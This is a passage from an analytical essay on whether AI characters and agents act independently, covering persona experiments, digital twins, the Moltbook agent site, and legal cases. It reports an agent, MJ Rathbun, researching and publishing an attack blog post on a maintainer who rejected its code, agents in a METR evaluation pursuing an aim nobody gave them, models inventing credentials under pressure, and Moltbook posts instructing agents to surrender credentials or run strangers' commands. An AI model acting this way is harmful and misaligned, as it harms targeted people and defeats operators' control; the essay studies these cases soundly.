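π(*a*) ∝ *q*(*a*) × *w*(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the probability of action *a*, *q*(*a*) is how strongly the persona calls for it, and *w*(*a*) is how strongly the model tends to produce it regardless of persona. Suppose a persona favours confronting a rival over waiting by 4 to 1, while the model alone favours waiting by 3 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 4 to 3 for confrontation, so the character confronts the rival about 57 percent of the time.

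The analysis covered 2,824 choices by characters who still gave answers that fitted their personas when interviewed during the story. In about three-quarters of these choices, the model's default already fell within what the persona accepted, so a character could be entirely faithful to its persona without the persona affecting how hard the character pushed. Depending on the model, characters stayed within their personas in 80 to 86 percent of choices, but the persona demonstrably changed the label of a faithful action in only 7 to 18 percent.

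In the remaining quarter of choices, the persona and the model's default disagreed. The character followed the persona in 54 to 68 percent of these cases for five of the models, and in 36 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The default was usually more cautious than the persona. It was weaker than the persona called for in about one in six of all choices, and stronger in about one in ten. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder a fifth of the time.

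The caution also affected how the stories ended. The human authors resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 stories, but only 7 of the 240 replays finished with a goal achieved. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but in all six models' replays she has neither accepted nor refused by the end.

The character whom Zhang and colleagues call Isolde Varne shows the pattern most clearly. Her persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she said so in every interview, with a perfect score for traits. Yet when a situation called for force, she chose a more cautious option, exactly as the model did without her persona. The model's default behavior predicts this act better than her psychology does, so by the criterion the act counts as a performance by something other than her. In many other cases where the two predictions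 differ, the persona's is better, so the criterion can evidently give different verdicts on different acts of one character.

The experiment does not establish that Isolde has a timid player, because it did not test whether aims explain the shared tendency better than a fixed bias does. A fixed bias could produce such a tendency without a player, just as a piano gives its own tone to every piece played on it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing the persona leaves the default that later training produced, which is roughly the Assistant, rather than the bare model. The Assistant may therefore have been playing Isolde. In that case she would be a representation, and it would still be unresolved whether the Assistant is one too.

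The percentages probably understate the personas' effect, because the researchers kept the earlier part of each replay, which had been written with the persona in place. The percentages are also based on only one replay of each story by each model, and on a single judge model, whose labels the researchers checked against their own annotations.

### A particular history or only a profile

A persona describes a type of person, so many people can fit it. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a test of whether a character's answers come from the particular life it has been assigned. It uses two invented women called Mara, both 30-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same education, hobbies and personality. One Mara built robots in Seattle in her twenties and has never been to Asia. The other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years.

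If someone asks Mara where she found the best matcha near Kyoto's Kamo River, a model that has only the shared profile may use what it has learned about Kyoto to describe a tea shop. The reply would suit Mara's personality, but the Mara from Seattle has never been there and should say so. Being a particular person involves lacking other people's experiences as well as remembering one's own.

He and Yu prove a limit on how well a model can do with the profile alone. Suppose *m* histories share a profile, and take a question for which no answer is valid for more than one of them. The model receives the same input whichever history is the assigned one, so its answers have the same probabilities each time. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that its answer is valid for history *i*. Since no answer can count twice,

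*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ ≤ 1

and the average over the histories is at most 1/*m*. For the two Maras, that is one half.

So far they have reported only a small pilot, which used two pairs of invented people and put 22 questions to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The full benchmark is planned to have about 10,000 questions. Ten of the pilot questions could be used to tell the two members of a pair apart. When given only a profile, both models scored 0 percent on these ten, mostly because their answers fitted neither history. When given access to the assigned history in some form, the models scored between 87.5 and 100 percent.

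The models made mistakes even when they received exactly the records they needed. Under pressure from the questioner, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed that its character had attended a 2018 genetics symposium in Chicago that never took place. Claude Opus 5 explained biochemistry that its character had never studied and claimed to have medical training.

The design is useful because it detects dependence directly, by exchanging one Mara's records for the other's, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the answers change. However, the answers depend on a document. Neither Mara lived in Seattle or Kyoto, and an actress who had memorised the file would do just as well, so passing the test is not a sign of agency. Failing it is not a sign of lacking agency either, since a woman who had lost all memory of Kyoto would get the matcha question wrong but could still order her own tea. He and Yu acknowledge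 that passing would not establish consciousness or personhood.

### Imitations of real people

When a language model imitates a living person, researchers can compare its answers with the person's own. In an early study, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's writings and put the same philosophical questions to him and to the model. Experts on Dennett's work picked out his real answers more often than they would have by chance, but much less often than the researchers had expected.

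Joon Sung Park and colleagues worked on a larger scale in 2024, using two-hour interviews to simulate over 1,000 people. They compared each simulation's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, with the person's own answers. They divided the simulation's accuracy by the share of her own answers that the person repeated two weeks later, because people do not answer consistently. For example, if she repeats 80 percent of her answers and the simulation matches 68 percent, its normalised accuracy is 68/80 = 0.85.

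Simulations based on both interviews and surveys scored 0.86, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the same figure and reports that simulations given only demographic information scored 0.74. Most of the match therefore required only facts that each participant shared with many other people. On economic games, where people choose what to do with money, the score was only 0.66.

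Researchers now call such imitations digital twins. A common test bed is Twin-2K-500, a collection of survey answers from over 2,000 people. As *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes it, a model can read a person's answers to 500 questions and must predict her answers to 88 others. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports that the basic twins were right 71.7 percent of the time, about 87.7 percent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects examined.

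*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports much weaker results for twins built from over 500 answers per person. Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's responses and those of their twins averaged 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information.

High accuracy is compatible with weak correlation. If 80 people in 100 would return a lost wallet, a model that always answers "return it" is right 80 percent of the time but cannot identify the 20 who would keep the money. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern when models inferred people's personality scores from those people's writing. Many models gave scores close to the population average or to their own default estimates. GPT-4 was the best at detecting what was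 particular to each person, but it did so only for some traits.

### Departing from the original and matching it

These results show why resemblance is a poor measure of independence. A twin that wrongly says a generous woman would keep the wallet may just be a poor likeness of her, as CarynAI may have been of Marjorie. Isolde departed from her persona when she retreated, most likely because of how the model's makers had trained it. The retreat made her more independent of her written description but not of the makers.

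Agreement is just as hard to interpret. At most of the choices in the ANIMASK stories, the model would have acted consistently with the persona even without it, so its fidelity did not prove that the persona was responsible. Similarly, a twin that always gives the popular answer will match most people on most questions without depending on any particular person.

A twin's answer depends on the woman it imitates if the answer would have been different had she been different. One can test this by altering her interview, as exchanging the Maras' records does, and seeing whether the answer changes. The test works equally well when the twin is wrong about her, because a wrong answer still depends on her if a different woman would have led to a different error.

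Even a clear result would not settle whose act it is. An impressionist's jokes depend closely on the politician he imitates, but he is the one telling them, and he still would be if he had done his research so badly that the politician was unrecognisable. The jokes are his because he chooses and delivers them for his own reasons, such as wanting a laugh, and nobody could discover that by comparing his script with the politician's speeches.

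The difference matters in practice when a twin can do more than answer questionnaires. Suppose a woman's twin has access to her email and, without her permission, sends her employer a letter of resignation. She has not resigned, even if the letter is word for word the one she would have written that afternoon.

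## Observing deployed agents: who is acting

An AI agent with its own accounts can send emails, publish articles and submit code as well as answer questions. By early 2026 many thousands of agents were posting in public, so researchers could look for independence in real activity. But they mostly had to judge independence by what the agents posted and when.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site similar to Reddit where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. Some wrote about being conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism or declared humanity obsolete. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read the site's database, and that about 17,000 human accounts were running its 1.5 million agents. The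 news site 404 Media reported that people could post as any agent.

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's files and accounts. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scheduler wakes each agent at set intervals by inserting a prompt into its session. The agent works through a checklist, which may lead it to read the feed, post, comment or vote, and then stops until the next wake-up. In its instruction file, Moltbook told agents to leave at least four hours between visits and suggested topics, such as something they had helped their human with that day. Each agent also has a file called SOUL.md, in which a person describes its personality, interests and limits.

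Suppose one of these agents announces a new religion. Its owner may have typed the announcement, told the agent to write one, described a prophet in its personality file a week earlier, or done none of these things.

### Gaps between posts

Li tried to separate such cases by timing. An agent that wakes only on schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person who prompts it whenever they have an idea will make the intervals less even. Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. The full study covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days.

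For example, suppose two agents each post five times in sixteen hours. The first leaves gaps of 4, 3, 5 and 4 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.18. The second leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.2, so the coefficient is about 1.3. Li would label the first agent autonomous and the second human-influenced.

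| Coefficient of variation | Li's label | First ten days (7,807 agents) | All fourteen days (9,838 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 36.9% | 54.8% |

The ten-day analysis classified only agents with at least three posts, and the fourteen-day analysis only those with at least five. Most agents posted too rarely to be classified, so the 54.8% amounts to 5,387 agents, about a tenth of the total.

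Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous to the first post containing each theme's keywords. None of these posts came from an agent labelled autonomous. In the ten-day analysis, the first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing, and the first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the mixed range. The agents that first mentioned a secret language and "my human" had posted too little to classify. Li attributes "my human" to the platform because the phrase appears in Moltbook's suggestions.

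Li concludes that people were behind the famous episodes, but the timing evidence for this is weak. At that stage 26.5% of the classified agents counted as autonomous, so four of them picked at random would include no autonomous agent about 29% of the time. The coefficient also describes an agent's whole record rather than any particular post, so an agent whose owner often interrupted it could still have founded a religion while the owner was away. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had more direct evidence. He traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts, or to posts that did not exist on the site.

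### A timer is not an agent

A steady rhythm shows only that a timer is running, and a free-running clock also has a steady rhythm. An owner could write a month of posts in advance and have a program publish one every four hours. Every word would be the owner's, yet Li's method would label the account autonomous. Li accepts that operators could imitate the rhythm but expects that other signs, such as the content of the posts, might reveal them.

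The method also penalises agents for being selective. An agent decides at each wake-up whether to post, and among agents that nobody interrupts, those that almost always post are the most likely to count as autonomous. If an agent posts at random on a proportion *p* of its wake-ups, its long-run coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts every time scores 0, and one that posts half the time scores about 0.71, which is in the mixed range. Only an agent that posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups scores below 0.5.

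Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments in the first ten days. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li takes this precision as a sign of human control, with one person running a script. That is plausible, but elsewhere Li treats regular timing as evidence of autonomy.

If people wrote or prompted the irregular agents' posts, we might expect those posts to read differently. Li had a language model score every post for signs of human influence, such as advertising or reports of completed tasks. In the ten-day data, these scores were modestly linked to timing, which Li presented as confirmation of the method. In the fourteen-day analysis, the link has a Cramér's V of only 0.04, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Timing was just as weakly linked to the type of account the owner had.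 Li now describes timing, content and ownership as separate dimensions of behaviour. That may be right, but then content and ownership no longer support reading irregular timing as a sign of human influence.

Li also found that human influence fades quickly in conversation, halving about every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies. However, much of the measured decline was a drop in text length, and replies on Moltbook were short whichever kind of agent had started the thread. The average fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 words two steps down in threads begun by human-influenced agents, and from 113 to 22 in threads begun by autonomous agents.

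### The shutdown as a check

Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the security breach and reopened on 3 February. It had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treats this as a natural experiment. People who were actively prompting their agents would notice quickly, while an agent left on its timer would stay locked out until its owner happened to check. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

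The 36.9% figure conflicts with the study's main result, in which 54.8% of classified agents were irregular. It matches the ten-day analysis, in which 2,877 of 7,807 agents had a coefficient above 1. Li seems to have kept the old comparison after extending the data and raising the minimum number of posts. The early returners would still differ from the 54.8% figure, but by much less.

A more serious problem with the 87.7% is that the shutdown itself may have made agents look irregular. Li says the site was down for 44 hours, but the study's timestamps give about 68, and its description of the method does not mention removing this gap from the agents' records. Consider an agent that posts exactly every four hours, five times before the shutdown and five times after it. It has eight gaps of 4 hours and one of 68. The mean is 11.1 hours, the standard deviation 20.1 and the coefficient about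 1.8, so this perfectly regular agent would be classified as human-influenced because of the shutdown. Every agent that returned early and had also posted before the shutdown would have such a gap, so most of them might look irregular even if nobody had prompted them.

Li also reports that the autonomous share reached its highest level, 47.9%, after the restart, which fits poorly with the claim that human-operated agents came back first. Li attributes such rises partly to newly registered agents. A measurement that starts after the restart would also leave out the 68-hour gap.

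The supposedly autonomous agents needed their operators to log them in again, just as the others did. This shows that they depended on their operators for access to the site, but not that their posts were their operators' acts. Similarly, an employee whose office pass stops working needs someone to issue a new one, but she still does her own work.

### Personas and their owners

*When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs' security study of 228,684 Moltbook posts, considers how people configure the agents rather than when the agents post. It describes a Moltbook agent as "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor", because people write the files that set its beliefs, manner and topics. An agent follows these files whether it posts at regular or irregular times, even if nobody has touched it for a week.

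But a file doesn't necessarily determine everything an agent does. In the ANIMASK stories, a character's persona often made no difference to how forcefully the character acted. 10a Labs also acknowledges that some owners give their agents a lot of freedom, and that exchanges among agents can produce outcomes no single person controls. However, no single driver controls a traffic jam either, so those outcomes are weak evidence of agency.

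An operator can also lose control of an agent to someone else. 10a Labs found 3,378 posts with explicitly malicious content, including instructions for agents to hand over credentials or run a stranger's commands. The study did not measure whether any agent obeyed. An agent that obeyed would be acting independently of its operator, but only because it was carrying out the stranger's plan.

Owners seem to influence their agents in less deliberate ways too. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared 43 features, such as topics, moral vocabulary and sentence length. The agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This was true even of agents without a public description on Moltbook, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that agents absorb their owners' habits through everyday use. But the public description is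 separate from the private personality file, so some of these owners may still have configured their agents to resemble them.

About a third of the agents (34.6%) revealed personal information about their owners, ranging from occupations to health and money problems. These posts depended on the owners for their content, but few owners can have wanted them, and a single score for independence from the owner would not capture both.

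Moltbook later had far fewer active accounts. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) counted 202,213 posts from 3,479 accounts between 19 April and 3 May. In the sample they analysed, two accounts produced 44% of the posts that made strong claims on behalf of AI agents as a group. Cha and Kim point out that the text is consistent with campaigning, but also with prompts or training that inclined the accounts to make such claims. They could not verify that all the accounts were non-human.

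### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

One case from February 2026 is better documented, because the target investigated it and the operator eventually came forward. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library for drawing charts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. Willison (2026) records that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent had researched Shambaugh for the post, which was about 1,100 words long.

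Like Li, Shambaugh looked at timing. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The regular activity makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but the operator could have ordered the attack in a single message without changing this pattern.

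The operator then contacted Shambaugh anonymously and called the project a social experiment. By the operator's account, the agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own reminders and blog about its work. The operator sent it brief messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After other people complained, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but left it running for six days after the attack.

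The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. Nothing in the file mentioned attacking anyone. The agent was also invited to revise the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

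Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had been pretending to be an AI. His reasons for the first option included the speed of the research, its factual errors and the difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's misspelt statement. For the last option, he cited Li's study as estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity. But Li's figure is a share of the classifiable accounts, and it covers humans prompting bots as well as humans posing as them.

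If the agent did act without instructions, the character in the file, a programming god who never backs down, explains the attack much better than the operator's aim of fixing bugs. By the criterion from the Dungeons and Dragons example, this is a reason to treat the attack as the character's own act. However, angry posts from rejected contributors are also a familiar kind of internet writing, and a language model might produce one for that reason alone.

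How far the attack depended on the operator depends partly on who wrote "Don't stand down". If the operator wrote it, they made an attack more likely without choosing the victim, like an owner who trains a dog to be fierce. If the agent added the line itself, it was more independent of its operator, although OpenClaw's developers had invited it to edit the file. A complete history of the file might show who wrote the line, but the operator did not provide one.

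The agent's own statements are not much help. In one comment it said its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. It also said it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance.

### Working without intervention

Companies can measure more directly how often people step in. Anthropic timed the turns of its programming agent, Claude Code. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, stops to ask something or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

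Anthropic also counted how often its own staff intervened. According to the company's text, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic infers that its models could handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

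These figures measure how long an operator leaves the agent alone. That depends on the agent's abilities, but also on the length of the job, the speed of the computer and the patience of the user. For example, a turn may last longer because the user is at lunch and doesn't interrupt it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic doubts better models fully explain the longer turns. If they did, the company would have expected sudden jumps when new models came out, but the rise was steady.

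A long turn isn't always a sign of good judgement. One agent might stop after two minutes to ask whether it should delete a customer's records, while another deletes them without asking and carries on for an hour. The agent that stopped may have been exercising more control over what it did.

People also confuse working time with a figure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic explains, in a passage quoted by Ftrain, that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. An agent might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes, or work for hours on a simple one and still fail. Neither figure shows where the agent's goal came from, and in most of these sessions it presumably came from the user.

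In August 2026, METR reported that agents in an evaluation had pursued an aim that nobody had given them. In pursuing that aim, they were independent of the evaluators, even though the evaluators had started them and set their task. This is a stronger kind of independence from an operator than working through a long turn, because an agent can work alone for hours and still do only what its user asked.

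Whether the agents were also independent of their makers depends on how the aim arose. Training may have rewarded similar behaviour without anyone intending it, much as parents who give in to tantrums can teach a child to throw more of them. In that case the makers caused the aim but did not choose it. Deery and Nahmias propose checking whether an act depends on the designer's intention. By that test, the aim would count as independent if the makers would have trained it out had they noticed it. Requiring that the aim not come from training at all would be too strict, since upbringing shapes people's aims too.

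## Independence as something people and courts ascribe

The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun denied ordering the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and Shambaugh tried to determine whether the agent had acted alone. Some social scientists would say that he could not have settled this by examining the agent, because they see agency as a status that people grant to one another and occasionally to things.

### Agency as an attribution

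Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), argue that researchers should ask when people treat an AI system as an agent instead of how much agency it has. They draw on the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". Ahearn thought it unhelpful to speak of more, less or no agency, and wanted researchers to study how particular societies understand agency.

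In ergative languages, speakers mark a boy who throws a rock differently from a boy who falls. In some of these languages, such as Samoan, the grammar can give anthropologists clues to whom or what a speaker regards as an agent. English speakers can more easily leave this open, as when a child says that a vase broke.

Timaite and Castelle also adopt an account by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions:

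- Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react.
- Accountability is a matter of how others respond. They praise or blame the behaviour, and they recognise rights and duties to behave in certain ways and to give reasons.

A delivery robot that plans a route around stairs shows flexibility, but its customers don't expect it to justify the route. Timaite and Castelle conclude that today's systems have little agency in the relational sense. They suggest asking users whether they would give an AI agent a present and expect one in return.

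In a comparison of six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research, chosen as typical examples, all six required some control over behaviour, but five treated agency purely as a property of an individual and left out accountability. The exception came from Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied systems of many interacting agents and thought that one agent might owe another a favour.

Timaite and Castelle suspect that companies benefit from talk of increasingly agentic AI, because it can shift blame from developers to their products. They also criticise experiments in which researchers tell a language model to want something that requires deceit and then report that it deceived. They think these researchers treat the model as an accountable agent before the test begins. That is a fair objection to those experiments, but it doesn't apply to the agents METR reported on in August 2026, which pursued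 an aim nobody had given them.

The attribution view has trouble explaining how agency begins, because attributing agency is itself an act. If a woman's complaint about her neighbour is her own act only because a third person treats it as hers, then the third person's treatment is his own act only because somebody else treats it as his. Timaite and Castelle could reply that people grant agency to one another all at once, much as the speakers of a language give its words their meanings without anyone having to go first. But they also quote the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who say that not every entity can grant agency. Whatever qualifies people to grant it presumably isn't another attribution.

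Solitary action is also a problem for the view. A shipwrecked woman who lights a fire has nobody to hold her accountable, yet lighting the fire is her act. One could reply that people would hold her accountable if they were there. That seems right, but they would do so because of something about her, such as her reasons for wanting a fire.

Timaite and Castelle do not rely on attribution alone. They find that current language models lack flexibility as well as accountability, and flexibility is a capacity that a system, or a combination of people and machines, may really have or lack. Their criticism of the deception experiments also implies that an ascription of agency can be unjustified. If so, observers can be wrong about agency, just as they can be wrong about a real pattern or, once they have agreed on a frame, about what a system does within it.

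### What users think and how they behave

Symons and Abumusab deny that users' opinions can settle what a chatbot is. They point out that developers give chatbots first-person pronouns, invented histories and imaginary bodies, which encourage users to treat the chatbots as people. If users' perceptions were enough to make a program an agent, a company could make it one by changing "this service" to "I" in its replies.

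Timaite and Castelle can reply that by attribution they mean a social practice of holding someone accountable, which is much harder to manufacture than a passing impression. They also object that Symons and Abumusab, while allowing agency to vary with context, still treat it as something an individual possesses. This describes Symons and Abumusab's position accurately, but it refutes them only if agency isn't something an individual can possess, which is the point in dispute.

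The robotics researchers Ryan Jackson and Tom Williams distinguished perceived social agency, which depends on the user's point of view, from actual social agency, which they thought was better analysed from the developer's. Symons and Abumusab think this contrast is drawn too quickly. They do not simply defer to engineers, because developers may themselves be surprised by the part their creations come to play in society.

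People's behaviour can also differ from their stated beliefs. Symons and Abumusab mention a user who told a chatbot that it wasn't real, sent it pictures of a family trip to Disneyland anyway, and thanked it. An observer who saw only the pictures and the thanks might conclude that the user took the chatbot for an agent, while a questionnaire might show the opposite. Anyone who holds that ascription settles the matter would have to decide whether the behaviour or the stated belief counts.

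### Whether to stop talking about autonomy

If people cannot agree on what makes a machine autonomous, perhaps they should stop using the word. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, comes close to recommending this. The essay responds to Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who distinguish three kinds of agency that people might credit to artefacts:

- An artefact may simply contribute to an outcome, as a spacecraft's steering system does.
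- It may act on someone's behalf, as a program that trades shares does.
- It may be autonomous.

Tollon accepts the idea of agency in the first two cases but has reservations about autonomy. Engineers call a system autonomous if it operates without much human control. Moral philosophers often use the word to mean that someone freely chooses how to act, which Johnson thinks only human beings do.

Tollon's objection to the engineering sense comes from Richard Alterman, who questioned the distinction between preparing a system and running it. When a running system hits an error, its developers take it back, repair it and restart it. Any intelligence it shows is therefore a joint product of people and machine, and Tollon concludes that "autonomous" does not accurately describe how such systems are designed.

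Alterman's point is a good reason not to give a machine all the credit for its abilities, but it doesn't show that the machine is never independent while it runs. Sharing credit doesn't determine whose act it is, just as it doesn't for a pupil and a teacher. The point is about independence from a maker, and it leaves open whether the machine is independent of its operator between repairs.

Tollon objects that the moral sense brings in the free will debate. Johnson's version assumes that human decisions are not determined, so nobody could apply it to a machine without first settling whether that is true of people. This is a strong objection to Johnson, but other accounts avoid the problem. Tollon mentions some, such as accounts based on the ability to act in accordance with one's aims. List's conditions for free will also do not require a break in the laws of nature.

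The essay also gives a reason to keep autonomy separate from responsibility. Suppose someone programs a military drone with a target, and the drone flies there and attacks without further help, but the people there turn out to be civilians. The drone operated autonomously in the engineers' sense, but the fault lies with whoever chose the location. Dropping the word "autonomous" would not make it clearer whose act the attack was. Tollon suggests asking how a system's behaviour might be independent of its designers, which is more precise but keeps the idea of independence.

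### What prompts people to see an agent

People need very little evidence to see agency. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people who fought, chased or hid. The shapes did not respond to anything, because the film fixed their movements in advance.

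A more recent experiment kept the machinery the same and changed its presentation. Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest rode in the same self-driving car after the experimenters had given it a name, Iris, and a female voice. People rated Iris higher than the nameless self-driving car on questions such as how well it could anticipate events and plan a route.

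People rated the self-driving car with a name and a voice above the nameless one. A name and a voice do not help a car plan a route, so the higher ratings cannot reflect a difference in how the cars drove. People rated the nameless self-driving car above the ordinary one, so they also took into account what the cars could do.

The simulation ended with a crash that was clearly another driver's fault. People blamed the nameless self-driving car more than the ordinary car, but they blamed the self-driving car named Iris less than the nameless one. Blame therefore did not consistently increase as people credited the car with more of a mind, so blame alone would be a poor measure of whether they saw it as an agent.

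The way a being's decision-making is described can affect whether people think it has free will. Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran tested this in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism* (2007) by telling students about beings on another planet whose earlier states completely determined their decisions. Some students read an explanation of the decisions in terms of chemical reactions and neural processes, and others read one in terms of thoughts, desires and plans. The second group was more willing to credit the beings with free will.

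The two explanations need not describe different processes, since a brain that makes plans also undergoes chemical reactions. So the students may have been responding to whether a decision was described in terms of chemistry or plans. They may instead have assumed that if chemistry explained a decision, the being's plans had nothing to do with it, an inference Kim draws in his exclusion argument and List resists in his account of causes. The experiment was about imaginary living beings, but people might also react differently to reading that a language model "multiplied some large tables of numbers" than to reading that it "decided to refuse".

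Even people who use the same system disagree about whether it has agency. Timaite and Castelle report an experiment by Anicker and Golo Flaßhoff in which participants talked to ChatGPT and then filled in a questionnaire. Some attributed agency to ChatGPT and others did not. The participants had different conversations, so some may have seen more impressive behaviour. But if they were all judging the same underlying system, they can't all have been right, unless agency is relative to the observer or belongs to the character in each conversation.

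According to Timaite and Castelle, an experiment by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer suggests that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. That may be because they doubt the robot acted, or because a robot can't pay compensation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people separately who acted and who should be held accountable.

### Writers whose characters surprise them

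Fiction writers often say that their characters refuse to follow the plot or start talking without permission. Marjorie Taylor, Sara Hodges and Adèle Kohányi (2003) call this the illusion of independent agency. Of the 50 fiction writers they interviewed, 92 percent reported at least some experience of it. Published writers described it more often and in more detail, so the researchers suggested that it might be related to expertise.

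John Foxwell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 181 professional writers in collaboration with the Edinburgh International Book Festival. Sixty-three percent said they heard their characters' voices, and 61 percent said their characters could act of their own accord. Some writers could talk with a character as if with another person, while others felt less separation between the character and themselves. Writers who have such experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the percentages may not hold for writers in general.

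Taylor and her colleagues explain the illusion partly by practice. Someone who has imagined a character for months may no longer have to work out consciously what that character would say. The words then come without any feeling of effort, much as an experienced driver changes gear without deciding to. If this is right, the character still depends on the writer's mind, even though it is independent of the writer's deliberate control.

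These reports are another reason not to treat a maker's surprise as evidence of a separate agent. A novelist who finds that her detective won't arrest the butler has probably noticed that the arrest would be out of character. The best explanation of the detective's behavior refers to her skill and her standards for a good story, so the detective is still a representation by the test that Keeling and Street's Dungeons and Dragons example suggests. We can also ask the novelist why she changed the ending, and she can still delete the chapter.

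With a chatbot, it is harder to say who corresponds to the novelist, as the dispute over who might be playing the Assistant showed. So the writers' experience shows that a figure can seem independent without being a separate agent, but not that every such figure is only a depiction.

### An airline's chatbot

Courts have to decide who is responsible for what a machine does, even without an agreed theory of agency. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after travel, as explained on a page linked from the chatbot's answer.

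Air Canada refused a refund. The tribunal ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

Air Canada argued before a tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the submission remarkable and wrote that it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". People often attribute that description to the airline, but it was the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument.

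Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been an agent in its own right. Companies are commonly liable for what their human employees tell customers, even though those employees are agents. To escape liability, the airline needed to show that it was not responsible for the chatbot, and showing that the chatbot had acted would not have established that.

Rivers held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada had not told him how the chatbot worked, so his decision could not depend on any process inside it. The result would presumably have been the same for a sophisticated language model and for a list of prepared answers. He relied on the airline's duty to take reasonable care and on whether Moffatt had reasonably trusted the reply.

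### California removes a defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) turned a similar principle into a statute. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lists the rule as section 1714.46.

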